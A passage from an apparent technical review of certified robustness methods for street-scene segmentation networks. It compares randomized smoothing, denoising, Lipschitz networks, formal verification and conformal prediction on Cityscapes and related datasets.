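The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/N, here about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1), and so on, until one exceeds its limit. Both corrections keep the probability of any false certificate in the image below α, and Holm never certifies fewer pixels than Bonferroni because its limits are never stricter.

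| Votes out of 100 | p-value at τ = 0.75 | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | passes | passes |
| 99 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | passes | passes |
| 98 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | passes | passes |
| 97 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | fails | passes once about 77% of pixels have passed |
| 96 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | fails | passes once about 97% of pixels have passed |

The threshold τ is nominally 75%, but with 100 copies a pixel needs 97 or 98 votes. A label with a true share of 0.80 is above τ, but it would reach 98 votes less than once in ten million attempts. It needs a true share of about 0.97 for an even chance of passing under Bonferroni. The formula for a single label would give that share a radius of about 0.47, but SegCertify reports 0.17. The certificate is therefore very cautious with only 100 copies, and more copies would bring the required share closer to τ.

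The choice of correction made little difference on real images. In most of the Cityscapes settings, Bonferroni abstained on at most 0.3 percentage points more pixels than Holm, and the largest gap was 1.7 points. Fischer and colleagues think this is because most true shares are far from τ. But Holm takes only a tenth of a second per image, so even a small gain justifies using it.

Too few copies can make certification impossible even when every copy agrees. With τ = 0.95 and 300 copies, a pixel with all 300 votes has a p-value of 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than 400 times the initial limit of 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Holm doesn't help, because the procedure stops when the smallest p-value in the image fails. The system would abstain on every pixel, even if the network labeled the scene identically in every copy. Certification at τ = 0.95 takes at least 419 copies if all of them agree, and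 with 500 copies a pixel can lose one vote and still pass. Fischer and colleagues found that with 300 copies, certified accuracy declined gently up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.93.

They also considered a weaker guarantee that allows up to a fixed number of false certificates. In their artificial problem with a million components, allowing a single error greatly increased the number of certified components. For a vehicle, one error in two million pixels is harmless, but an allowance of 0.1%, which they also tried on artificial data, would come to about 2,100 pixels in a Cityscapes image. That is enough to cover a distant pedestrian, and the procedure does not prevent the errors from falling in one place.

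### What the theorem guarantees within R

Fischer and colleagues state in their theorem that if the smoothed model gives a pixel a label at x, it produces the same output at every image within R of x. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) repeats this claim. The claim is too strong. The proof establishes that the top class cannot change within that radius, but not that its share stays above τ, so the model could still abstain at some of those images.

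The formula for a single label shows the gap. Take a pixel labelled person with a true share of 0.80, at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. The certified radius is 0.17, and an attacker makes a change of size 0.1, well inside it. Person's remaining share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) − 0.1/0.25) = Φ(0.84 − 0.40) ≈ 0.67.

The label "person" is still certain to win the vote, since 0.67 is more than half. But that share is below the threshold of 0.75, so the smoothed model may abstain on the altered image. The share is guaranteed to stay above 0.75 everywhere within R only if it is above about 0.91 on the clean image.

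Sampling makes it easier for an attacker to cause abstentions. In about 92% of runs, a pixel with a true share of 0.99 gets the 98 votes that the Bonferroni correction requires. A worst-case change of size R lowers its share to about 0.95, which is still far above τ, but the pixel then gets enough votes in only about 12% of runs. Cohen and colleagues had noted the same weakness in models that give one label per image, where an attacker can force frequent abstentions within the certified radius by pushing a share close to one half. They suggested proving a version of the theorem that preserves a margin between the top two classes.

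A useful guarantee remains for committed labels, meaning those the model gives instead of abstaining. If the model commits to person for a pixel at x, person has more than half the vote for that pixel at every image within R of x, and no other class can exceed τ there. Two images within R of each other can therefore never receive different committed labels for the same pixel, as with deterministic certificates.

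The same inequality rules out such an exchange of labels for changes up to 2R. If the model commits to road at some image z, person's share at z is below 1 − τ. If person's share at x is above τ, only a change larger than 2R can lower it that far. Between R and 2R, however, the class with the largest share on the clean image may be a different one that fell short of the threshold. In that range, a committed label on an altered image shows only that the clean image would have received the same label or an abstention.

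The results above apply to the ideal smoothed model, with exact shares. The software runs the test instead, and each run has a probability of up to α of certifying something false. Comparing two images takes two runs, so the risk of finding conflicting labels within R is at most 2α, or 0.002 in the settings above.

### The Cityscapes results of 2021

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes images with HRNetV2, a segmentation network they trained with noise at σ = 0.25. They ran it at several scales. At scale 0.5, for example, the software adds noise to the full image, halves its height and width, runs the network and enlarges the result. The shrinking counts as part of the base model, so the certificate still applies to the full-sized image. The multi-scale version averages the network's outputs over six scales and their mirror images.

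| Scale | σ | τ | Copies (n) | R | Certified pixel accuracy | mIoU | Abstention | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 84% | 43% | 7% | 70 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 54% | 6% | 76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 82% | 49% | 16% | 229 |
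| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
| Multi-scale | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 57% | 9% | 1,041 |

Half scale is the best compromise in most respects. Raising R from 0.17 to 0.82 at that scale lowers accuracy by six points and triples the computing time, which are modest drawbacks for a radius almost five times as large. The small drop in accuracy fits the view that, for most pixels, the leading label either gets nearly all the votes or falls far short of the threshold, so raising τ from 0.75 to 0.95 excludes few pixels.

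At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 86% at half scale and 34% at full scale. Fischer and colleagues attribute this gap to shrinking the image, which removes noise. If shrinking averages blocks of four pixels, it halves the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25, the noise level they trained the network on. Cohen and colleagues had similarly argued that larger images tolerate stronger noise because more pixels show the same content. But shrinking also erases thin and distant objects. At σ = 0.25, going from full to half scale left pixel accuracy at 88% but lowered mIoU from 59% to 54%, so the loss fell mainly on classes with few pixels.

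Fischer and colleagues also penalized the model during training when its predictions differed between noisy copies of the same image. At full scale and σ = 0.25, this raised the mIoU from 59% to 63%, while accuracy stayed at 88%. At a quarter scale, the penalty made the results slightly worse.

Anani and colleagues later ran SegCertify on 200 Cityscapes images and measured 89% accuracy and 7% abstention at R = 0.17. On ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in adverse conditions, accuracy was 67% and abstention 21%. Their main proposal is to certify a coarser label, such as vehicle, where the system would otherwise abstain.

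All of these settings are far too slow for driving. The base model alone takes about half a second per full-scale image on the same graphics card, a consumer model from 2018. Half-scale certification takes 76 seconds, during which a Cityscapes camera records almost 1,300 frames. Calculating the p-values takes about 30 of those seconds, and Fischer and colleagues had not optimised their code, so engineering could shorten the time considerably. Each image would still need a hundred or more runs of the network, and Massena and colleagues consider the method unusable when an answer is needed within a second.

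### Removing the noise before segmenting

The base model has to cope with heavy noise only because it receives the noisy copies directly. In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) first clean each copy with a diffusion model. Diffusion models are image generators trained to reverse a process that gradually turns pictures into pure noise, so they can also estimate what a noisy picture looked like before the noise was added. Laousy and colleagues calculate which stage of the process corresponds to the noise level σ, rescale the noisy copy to match that stage, and have the diffusion model predict the clean image in one step. An ordinary segmentation network then labels the result.

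The certificate needs no new proof because the theorem makes no assumptions about the base model f, which here combines the diffusion model and the segmentation network. Denoising lets engineers use an existing network without training it on noise. With a standard HRNet at full scale and σ = 0.25, adding the denoiser raised SegCertify's accuracy on Cityscapes from 18% to 58%.

Laousy and colleagues report that their method is on average 21 points more accurate than earlier methods on Cityscapes and Pascal Context, a collection of general photographs. This figure is misleading for street scenes. The table below gives certified accuracy on Cityscapes, with the abstention rate in brackets. The results for SegCertify at half scale come from Fischer and colleagues.

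| Method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, full scale, network trained on noise | 88% (11%) | 34% (40%) | 6% (31%) |
| SegCertify, half scale, network trained on noise | 88% (6%) | 86% (10%) | not tested |
| Denoiser and the same network, full scale | 70% (26%) | 55% (41%) | 36% (60%) |
| Denoiser and a large vision transformer, full scale | 77% (24%) | 65% (36%) | 47% (53%) |
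| Denoiser and ordinary HRNet, quarter scale | 78% (22%) | 68% (32%) | 46% (54%) |

At σ = 0.25, denoising is clearly worse than SegCertify, the 2021 method. At σ = 0.5, denoising does better than SegCertify at full scale, a setting in which SegCertify fails. Shrinking the image by half, which requires nothing extra, gives 86%, well above any of the denoising results.

The likely cause is the diffusion model's low resolution. It accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels, so a Cityscapes image shrinks to a quarter of its height and an eighth of its width before being enlarged again. A pedestrian 16 pixels wide shrinks to two pixels. Laousy and colleagues call this the main limitation and expect better results from denoisers that handle larger images. Denoising also increased computing time at full scale from 93 to 131 seconds.

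At high noise levels, denoising reduces certified errors, an advantage that accuracy alone doesn't show. At σ = 1.0 and full scale, plain SegCertify labels 6% of pixels correctly and abstains on 31%, so about 63% have certified but wrong labels. With the denoiser in front of the same network, that share falls to about 4%, because most of the errors become abstentions, which a system can detect.

However, a generator can invent or remove objects. Laousy and colleagues also tried denoising in many small steps instead of one. This removed a flower pot and a person reading from an indoor photograph, and lowered accuracy on Cityscapes at σ = 0.25 from 77% to 70%. They recommend the single step, which kept the objects in their examples. But if a denoiser replaced a pedestrian with road in nearly every noisy copy, the votes would agree on road and the wrong label would receive a valid certificate.

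### Uneven noise and a shared budget

SegCertify adds the same amount of noise everywhere, but the label of a pixel on the left pavement probably depends much more on its surroundings than on the far right of the image. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the image into a grid and smooths each cell's labels with a separate set of noisy copies. The copies for a given cell have little noise in that cell and more in distant ones. The relevant part of the image stays clear, while the heavy noise elsewhere protects the label against changes far away.

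The certificate for a pixel becomes a weighted condition. If s_d is the standard deviation of the noise on colour value d and q is the share of votes for the pixel's label, the label holds as long as

Σ δ_d²/s_d² < (Φ⁻¹(q))².

A change to a lightly noised cell counts much more towards the limit than a change to a distant cell. An attacker who wants to alter labels in several cells therefore has to divide the total allowed change among them.

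Suppose an image has two cells, with noise of 0.15 in a pixel's own cell and 1.0 in the other, and every label has a share of 0.90. Changing labels in one cell takes a perturbation of at least 0.19, and changing labels in both takes at least 0.27. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker could threaten either cell but not both, so half the labels are certain to survive. For real images, Schuchardt and colleagues solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the division of the attacker's budget that threatens the most pixels. Like the shared-budget guarantee of Massena and colleagues, the result gives the number of surviving labels but not their positions.

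The method had mixed results on Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects. With uniform noise of 0.1, a U-Net, a common segmentation network, had an mIoU of 46.3% and an average certified radius of 0.24. Varying the noise between 0.09 and 0.2 raised the mIoU by 6.1 points and the radius to 0.25. In another setting, the linear program extended the largest certifiable radius from 0.45 to 1.15. But a grid of 15 cells requires 15 sets of noisy copies. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave SegCertify the same total number of copies, it again mostly did better, except for some of the most accurate models.

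On Cityscapes, localized smoothing did not help any model accurate enough to be useful. Schuchardt and colleagues tested it with a grid of 24 cells on 50 images at half size. When it used the same total number of copies as SegCertify, it gave stronger certificates only for models with an mIoU of 11% or less. With 24 times as many copies as SegCertify, that limit rose to 21%, which is still far too low for driving. They suggest three possible explanations. They had not trained the networks on uneven noise, the grid may not match the regions that the network uses, and the network, DeepLabv3, is designed to draw on wide areas of the image. Drawing 153,600 copies took about 20 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card, and the linear program added less than three seconds.

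### Newer work on samples and the shape of the noise

Using a fixed number of noisy copies wastes computation. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) replaces the fixed sample with confidence sequences, statistical bounds that remain valid however often the software checks them. The software can therefore stop once it can tell whether a prediction is robust at the chosen radius, with the same guarantee as before. The method is for classification, but SegCertify makes the same yes-or-no decision at each pixel. The saving would probably be smaller for segmentation because every noisy copy is used for all the pixels, so the software could stop early only by abstaining on those still undecided. Each decision would also have to meet the much stricter error limit for two million tests.

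The largest recent gain in certified accuracy comes from changing the shape of the noise. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, argue that uniform noise tests a network on images that never occur. For each image, they find the 500 most similar images in the dataset and calculate the main directions in which these differ. They add large noise in directions where these images vary widely and none where they don't vary, then run SegCertify as before. On portraits, with an ordinary network that labels parts of the face, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 rose from 26.87% with uniform noise to 84.27%. At σ = 0.02, the gain was less than one percentage point.

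The two figures at σ = 0.5 describe different guarantees. The uniform certificate covers a ball that extends in every direction, while the new one covers an ellipsoid within a space of at most 500 dimensions and no changes outside that space. A full Cityscapes image has 6.3 million dimensions, so an attacker could leave that space with an almost invisible change. The comparison also favours the new method because Niazi and colleagues did not retrain the network on noise, and uniform smoothing depends heavily on that training.

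A further difficulty in using the certificate on the road is that the shape of the noise depends on the image, but the guarantee holds only while that shape stays fixed. A car that receives an altered image would find different neighbours than it would for the clean image, and so use different noise. It could not then conclude, as it can with uniform smoothing, that the clean image would have received the same label. This matters less for Niazi and colleagues' purpose, which is to handle natural variation rather than attackers. They did not test street scenes, however. Portraits show the same few features in roughly the same places, whereas two similar street images may differ by a whole pedestrian, and a few hundred neighbours may describe that kind of variation poorly.

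*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies SegCertify's threshold and abstention outside segmentation, to maps of the pixels that influenced a network's decision. For street scenes, the half-scale results from 2021 are still better than those of diffusion denoising at the noise levels where both have been tested. They are also better than those of localized smoothing for any model accurate enough to drive with.

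## Guarantees from bounded networks, formal verification and calibration data

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it needs about a hundred runs per image. A single run is enough if engineers build the network so that a small change to the image can change its output only slightly. Formal verification also avoids sampling, by analysing the layers of an ordinary network. Conformal methods base their guarantees on earlier images or random trials, and some can limit how often the system misses true labels, which no robustness certificate does.

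### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Before it picks a label, a segmentation network computes a score for every class at every pixel. Write F(x) for the complete list of scores. The network is L-Lipschitz if

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ,

so L limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. Ordinary convolutional networks also have such a limit, but computing it exactly is intractable. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives an upper bound, which is usually far too high. With 20 layers that could each double a difference, the bound is about a million. A certificate divides by L, so the radius would be uselessly small.

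Massena and colleagues hold every layer's limit at 1, so the product is also 1. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and can stretch it by at most the largest singular value of W. If W is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW is the identity matrix, the layer only rotates or reflects its input, without stretching it.

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. The first adds a penalty during training that pulls W towards orthogonality, but W may not become exactly orthogonal, and then the limit is only approximate. The second stores unrestricted numbers θ and computes W from them with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ). Training adjusts θ, and afterwards the software can usually compute W once and store it, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one. The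 third changes the training steps so that each one moves W from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Massena and colleagues computed W from unrestricted numbers. They started from DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, and also had to adapt its other parts. Where the network joins N branches end to end, they divided the result by √N, and where it adds them, they divided by N. They replaced the usual normalization layers, which can magnify small differences, with layers that only centre the signal. They left out attention, the mechanism behind transformers, because a standard attention layer has no finite limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional Lipschitz networks.

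### From a score margin to a radius

Suppose L is 1 and a pixel scores 2.10 for person and 1.96 for road, its closest rival. The margin M is 0.14. The shortest way for an attacker to close the gap is to lower the person score by 0.07 and raise the road score by 0.07, which moves the scores by √(0.07² + 0.07²) = 0.14/√2, or about 0.099. (Lowering the person score alone would take a movement of 0.14.) The scores can't move further than L times the change in the image, so the label is safe up to

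R = M / (√2 · L).

The network computes the margin anyway, so the certificate needs no extra run or random noise. In an ordinary network, a large margin is not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show an image on which a standard classifier has a margin of 10.2, yet that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

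Randomized smoothing relies on the same principle. Brau and colleagues explain that if p is a label's share of the vote, Φ⁻¹(p) can't change by more than 1/σ for each unit of change in the image. The noise sets this limit whatever the network, and the many runs are needed only to estimate p.

### How many pixels can fail together

The limit applies to all the scores at once, which gives the joint bound that the opening section illustrated with 100 equal pixels. Real pixels have different radii. For example, if four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.2 and the attacker has a budget of 0.1, certifying each pixel separately guarantees only the fourth label, because the other three radii are below 0.1.

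To flip several pixels, the attacker must move the scores of each one, and the squares of these movements add up. The squared radii are 0.0025, 0.0036, 0.0064 and 0.04, and the squared budget is 0.01. Flipping the two weakest pixels uses 0.0061. Adding the third brings the total to 0.0125, over the limit, so at most two pixels can fail. But any two of the three weakest pixels fit within the budget, so the bound does not show which one survives.

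For a whole image, the software sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, smallest first, until the sum exceeds the squared budget. The same sum can also give the budget an attacker would need to flip, say, half the pixels on an object. The count is pessimistic because it assumes an attacker could push the scores in any direction, while real changes to an image produce only some of these movements. When Massena and colleagues attacked their networks on photographs of pets, accuracy stayed above the guaranteed level, and the gap grew with the budget.

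### The speed comparison with SegCertify

Massena and colleagues compared their network with SegCertify, the smoothing method described in "Certifying labels by adding random noise", on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. SegCertify ran on an unconstrained DeepLabV3 trained with noise. The researchers tried six noise levels and reported the best for each number of runs. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, while it waits for the result.

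| Radius | Method | Runs of the network | Certified pixel accuracy | Seconds per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 | 1.4 m |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 | 830 m |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 | 860 m |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 | 1.4 m |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 | 840 m |
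| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 | 880 m |

The Lipschitz network is the first certified segmentation method fast enough for a moving car, which can tolerate a delay of 1.4 metres of travel but not 800 metres. However, it reached that speed on a data-centre graphics card, with images half the size of a full Cityscapes frame.

However, the factor of 600 overstates the difference between the two methods. Going from 60 to 120 runs added only 3 seconds, and going from 60 to 80 added 2.3, so each run takes roughly 0.05 to 0.12 seconds, and 120 runs take about 6 to 14 seconds. Most of the remaining time is probably spent calculating a p-value for each of a million pixels. With 120 runs, a label can have only 121 different vote counts, so the software could look up the p-values in a short table. With this change, SegCertify would still be about 60 to 140 times slower, and the car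 would travel at least 80 metres in that time.

The rows with 60 runs are weak evidence of how smoothing performs in general. At σ = 0.2 and a radius of 0.17, SegCertify needs a vote share above about 0.80. Even if all 60 runs agree, the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, far above the limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a million pixels, so SegCertify would abstain on every pixel. With so few runs, the method needs much heavier noise, which ruins the segmentation.

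More seriously, the two accuracy figures measure different things. SegCertify's 84.84% is the share of pixels that are correct and individually certified at 0.17. The Lipschitz network's 77.34% is a joint count, the share of pixels guaranteed to stay correct under any one attack, without identifying which pixels those are. Between budgets of 0.1 and 0.17, the network's guaranteed accuracy falls by 4.46 points, or about 47,000 pixels. If the same network produced the results at both budgets, the squared radii of those pixels add up to roughly 0.17² − 0.1² = 0.0189. That puts a typical radius at about 0.0006, far too small for these pixels to be individually certified at 0.1. The share of individually certified pixels must therefore be lower than the joint figure, possibly much lower, and Massena and colleagues do not report it.

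They also ran both methods on the same Lipschitz network, using 128-by-128-pixel pet photographs. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 copies to give a better certificate than the one-run bound. So SegCertify's lead on Cityscapes with only 80 or 120 copies probably comes from its more accurate base network.

### What the limit costs in accuracy

Holding every layer to a limit of 1 makes the network less accurate. When trained purely for accuracy on Cityscapes, the Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3 reached a pixel accuracy of 92.07% and an mIoU of 51.80%, against 94.41% and 64.55% for the ordinary version. As with smoothing, the drop is much larger for the average class than for pixels overall. The Lipschitz network's margins were also too small for useful certificates, so Massena and colleagues trained the network in the comparison with a loss function that increases margins but lowers accuracy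 somewhat.

The results for pedestrians are much worse than the overall figures. Massena and colleagues calculated the lowest IoU to which an attack could reduce the class person, either by removing person labels or by adding false ones:

| Attacker's budget | Guaranteed IoU for person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.37% |
| 0.01 | 31.76% |
| 0.025 | 21.15% |
| 0.05 | 11.43% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% |

At a budget of 0.1, the network guarantees 81.80% of all pixels but almost nothing about pedestrians. Pedestrians cover few pixels, and an attacker can use the whole budget on them, so a budget that is negligible for the image as a whole can be enough to remove them from the segmentation. These guarantees are lower bounds, so a real attack might do much less damage, but a planner that relies on them has to allow for the worst case.

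### Larger Lipschitz networks in 2026

The most accurate new Lipschitz networks classify whole images. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach from tens of millions of parameters to 2 billion by changing the training steps to keep the weights orthogonal. They also proved that a convolution acting on one channel at a time preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly flipping the sign of its values. They therefore replaced convolutions with a step that mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels and leaving others in place.

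On ImageNet, the largest network Hu and colleagues trained had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. At a radius of 0.14, which is closer to those in the street experiments, it reached 41.2%, barely above the 40.7% of an earlier network with 86 million parameters that was trained with additional generated images. Randomized smoothing with a much smaller network certifies 56% at that radius, according to Zargarbashi and colleagues. Size clearly helps, and Hu and colleagues saw no sign of the gains levelling off, but the gains are modest at small radii. They did not test segmentation. Their network ends by pooling the whole image into one list of numbers, so labelling pixels would require a different output stage.

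A deterministic certificate also depends on the computer's arithmetic, because the theorem applies to exact numbers and software rounds them. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers formally checked the code of a published certifier and found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although smaller attacks succeeded. A common algorithm for estimating a layer's limit approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and every radius too large. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers to save time, and Brau and colleagues point out that its limit then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

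### What formal verification computes

Formal verification takes a trained network, an image and a set of possible changes to that image, and works out which scores the network could produce under any of those changes. If the score for "person" at a pixel always stays above the score for every other class, none of the changes can alter that pixel's label. The result is deterministic, and the network needs no noise or special layers.

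The simplest version tracks ranges. If a colour value can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the software calculates the range of every number in the first layer, then in the second, and so on to the scores. These ranges always contain the true values but can become far too wide. If a later layer subtracts a number between 0.4 and 0.6 from an exact copy of itself, the result is always 0, but range arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. After dozens of layers, the ranges for person and road may overlap even though the label never changes, and the verifier then returns "unknown".

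An exact answer takes much more computation. Most networks contain units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit could do either within the set of changes, an exact verifier may have to consider both cases. Twenty such units allow about a million combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on large networks in the worst case. Practical verifiers therefore mostly use approximations that are tighter than simple ranges.

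Formal verifiers still can't handle street-scene networks. Massena and colleagues note that the 2022 edition of the main verification competition included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tried two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NNV, on segmentation networks with 5.5 to 14.8 million parameters. Both ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB of RAM and a 48 GB graphics card. The large sets of changes contributed to the failure, so these results don't establish an exact limit on network size. But the HRNetV2 network that Hashemi and colleagues used for Cityscapes is much larger, with 66 million parameters.

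Better algorithms would not remove every difficulty, because a verifier measures a network's robustness but does not improve it. If the set contains an attack, even a perfect verifier can only report it.

### Conformal prediction: from calibration data to coverage

All the guarantees so far compare the model's output on one image with its output on another. Conformal prediction compares the output with the truth, using calibration data, which are annotated examples not used in training.

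Suppose the task is to classify single images. For each of 99 calibration images, the engineer calculates an error score, for example 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class. The engineer takes the 95th smallest score as a threshold. If a new image comes from the same source, its error score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the others, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the threshold. For each new image, the system outputs every class whose error score would be within the threshold, perhaps "person or rider". This set contains the true class at least 95% of the time, a property called coverage. The argument needs no assumption about how the network works or how good it is, although a bad network gives larger sets.

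Segmentation needs some adjustment because the pixels of one image are not independent examples. If the network misses a pedestrian's arm, it has probably missed her shoulder too. The engineer therefore treats each image as one example and chooses an error measured over the whole image. Conformal risk control, a variant that Zargarbashi and colleagues also build on, then limits the average of that error.

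For a driving example, take 499 annotated images that each contain a pedestrian. The system flags a pixel as "possibly person" whenever its person score is above a threshold t, and the error is the share of true person pixels that it fails to flag. Lowering t can only reduce the error. To keep the average error on future images at or below α, the engineer picks the highest t for which

(sum of the 499 errors + 1) / 500 ≤ α.

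With α at 5%, the errors may add up to at most 24, an average of 4.8% per image. The extra 1 allows for the next image being a complete failure. It also sets a minimum number of images, which for α = 0.1% is 999, even if the system misses nothing in any of them.

This guarantee is about real pedestrians, so it covers the fallen man from the opening section, whom a model labelled as road in a prediction that had a valid certificate. If the calibration images include enough people like him, errors on them lower t until the system flags more such people, a correction that a robustness certificate can't provide.

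However, the guarantee covers only the average. An average miss rate of 5% could mean that the system misses 5% of every pedestrian, which is probably harmless, or that it misses one pedestrian in 20 completely. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, so a system could meet it by labelling the entire street "possibly person", which would be useless to a planner.

### How a change of weather breaks the condition

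The argument about positions holds only if the new image could just as well have been one of the calibration images, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If the engineer collected all 499 images in clear weather and the car then drives into fog, pedestrians are fainter and their scores are lower. The error on a foggy image then tends to land near the top of the list instead of being equally likely to land anywhere in it, so the threshold t is too high.

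Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system misses an average of 4.8% of person pixels in clear weather and 30% in fog. If a tenth of the driving is in fog, the overall average is 0.9 × 4.8% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.3%, which is above the promised 5%. During a foggy week it is 30%. The system's output doesn't reveal the change, because the car has no true labels to compare it with. Cityscapes would be a poor source of calibration data because Cordts and colleagues left out heavy rain and snow.

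Adding foggy images in the right proportion restores the overall average, but the system could still do badly in fog and make up for it in clear weather. Calibrating separately for fog gives a guarantee for fog, provided the car can tell when it is in fog. This requires new annotations, and labelling another 499 images to the Cityscapes standard, at an hour and a half each, would take about 750 hours. Using consecutive video frames would not help, because 500 frames from the same half-minute of driving amount to little more than one example.

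An attack breaks the condition too, since an image altered to hide a pedestrian does not come from the same source as the calibration images. Ordinary conformal prediction therefore gives no protection against attackers.

### Random changes to one image

Hashemi and colleagues use the conformal argument for a different purpose. They keep one image fixed and draw random changes to it, so the calibration data are altered copies of that image and need no annotation. Their method is a form of reachability analysis, which means that it estimates the range of scores the network can produce. The version they ran on Cityscapes works as follows:

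1. Draw random changes uniformly from a ball of radius r, run the network on each altered copy, and note the average of every score and its largest deviation from that average.
2. Draw 921 fresh changes. For each one, find the score that deviates most, relative to the deviations noted in step 1, and keep that one number.
3. Sort the 921 numbers and take the second largest as a scale factor.
4. Widen the range of every score by this factor. Certify a pixel if the bottom of the range for its class is above the top of the range for every other class.

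Step 2 reduces about 2.5 million scores to a single number, so one threshold covers every pixel and the method needs no correction for millions of tests. The 921 draws give at least 99.7% confidence that at least 99% of further random changes will leave all the certified labels unchanged.

On 200 Cityscapes images, the method left only 0.064% of pixels uncertified at a radius of 0.17, compared with 7% for SegCertify. At a radius of 0.82, it left 0.076% uncertified, compared with 39%. The method took 210 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 kilometres. The guarantee applies to the ordinary network, which avoids the loss of accuracy caused by training with noise.

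These results look far better than SegCertify's because the guarantee is far weaker. SegCertify covers every change in the ball, including the worst one. The guarantee from Hashemi and colleagues covers 99% of changes drawn uniformly from the ball, and in 6.3 million dimensions a uniform draw is almost harmless, because its length, almost exactly the ball's radius, is spread over all the colour values. At a radius of 0.17, a typical value changes by 0.00007, about a sixtieth of one brightness level, so storing the picture in the usual 256 levels would erase the change. An attacker concentrates a change of the same length in the few directions that matter, which a random draw practically never does. Successful attacks could fill nearly 1% of the ball without violating the guarantee. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge assuming a distribution for the changes, and leave a version for worst-case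 distributions to future work.

The method is more useful where the changes are random and an engineer can describe them. Hashemi and colleagues also tested it on CamVid images in which up to 6% of the pixels, all bright, were darkened by varying amounts. For larger changes like these, they tighten the predicted ranges with a "clipping block", which compresses the scores and replaces each new output with the nearest mixture of 4,000 sampled outputs. They then use the conformal step only to bound the error this introduces. Verification took about 18 minutes per CamVid image. In one case they checked the result with a million further draws, and about 3 in a million fell outside the predicted ranges, while the guarantee allowed 1 in 1,000.

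### Cheap approval with a known error rate

Proxy certificates, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, reverse the roles by letting the attacker choose the worst change within the radius. The randomness comes from which images the system receives and the noise it adds. The resulting marginal guarantee, described in the opening section, limits how often the system approves a flipped prediction.

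At run time, the software adds noise to the image once, runs the network once and approves the label if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold λ. To set λ, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 images, which need no annotation. False approvals are possible only on images that the full method fails to certify, so they choose the lowest λ at which the quick test rarely approves labels for those images.

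"Rarely" has to allow for the attacker, who can make approval more likely by moving the image. The smoothing formula limits this effect, so a target of α under attack becomes a stricter target on clean calibration images:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

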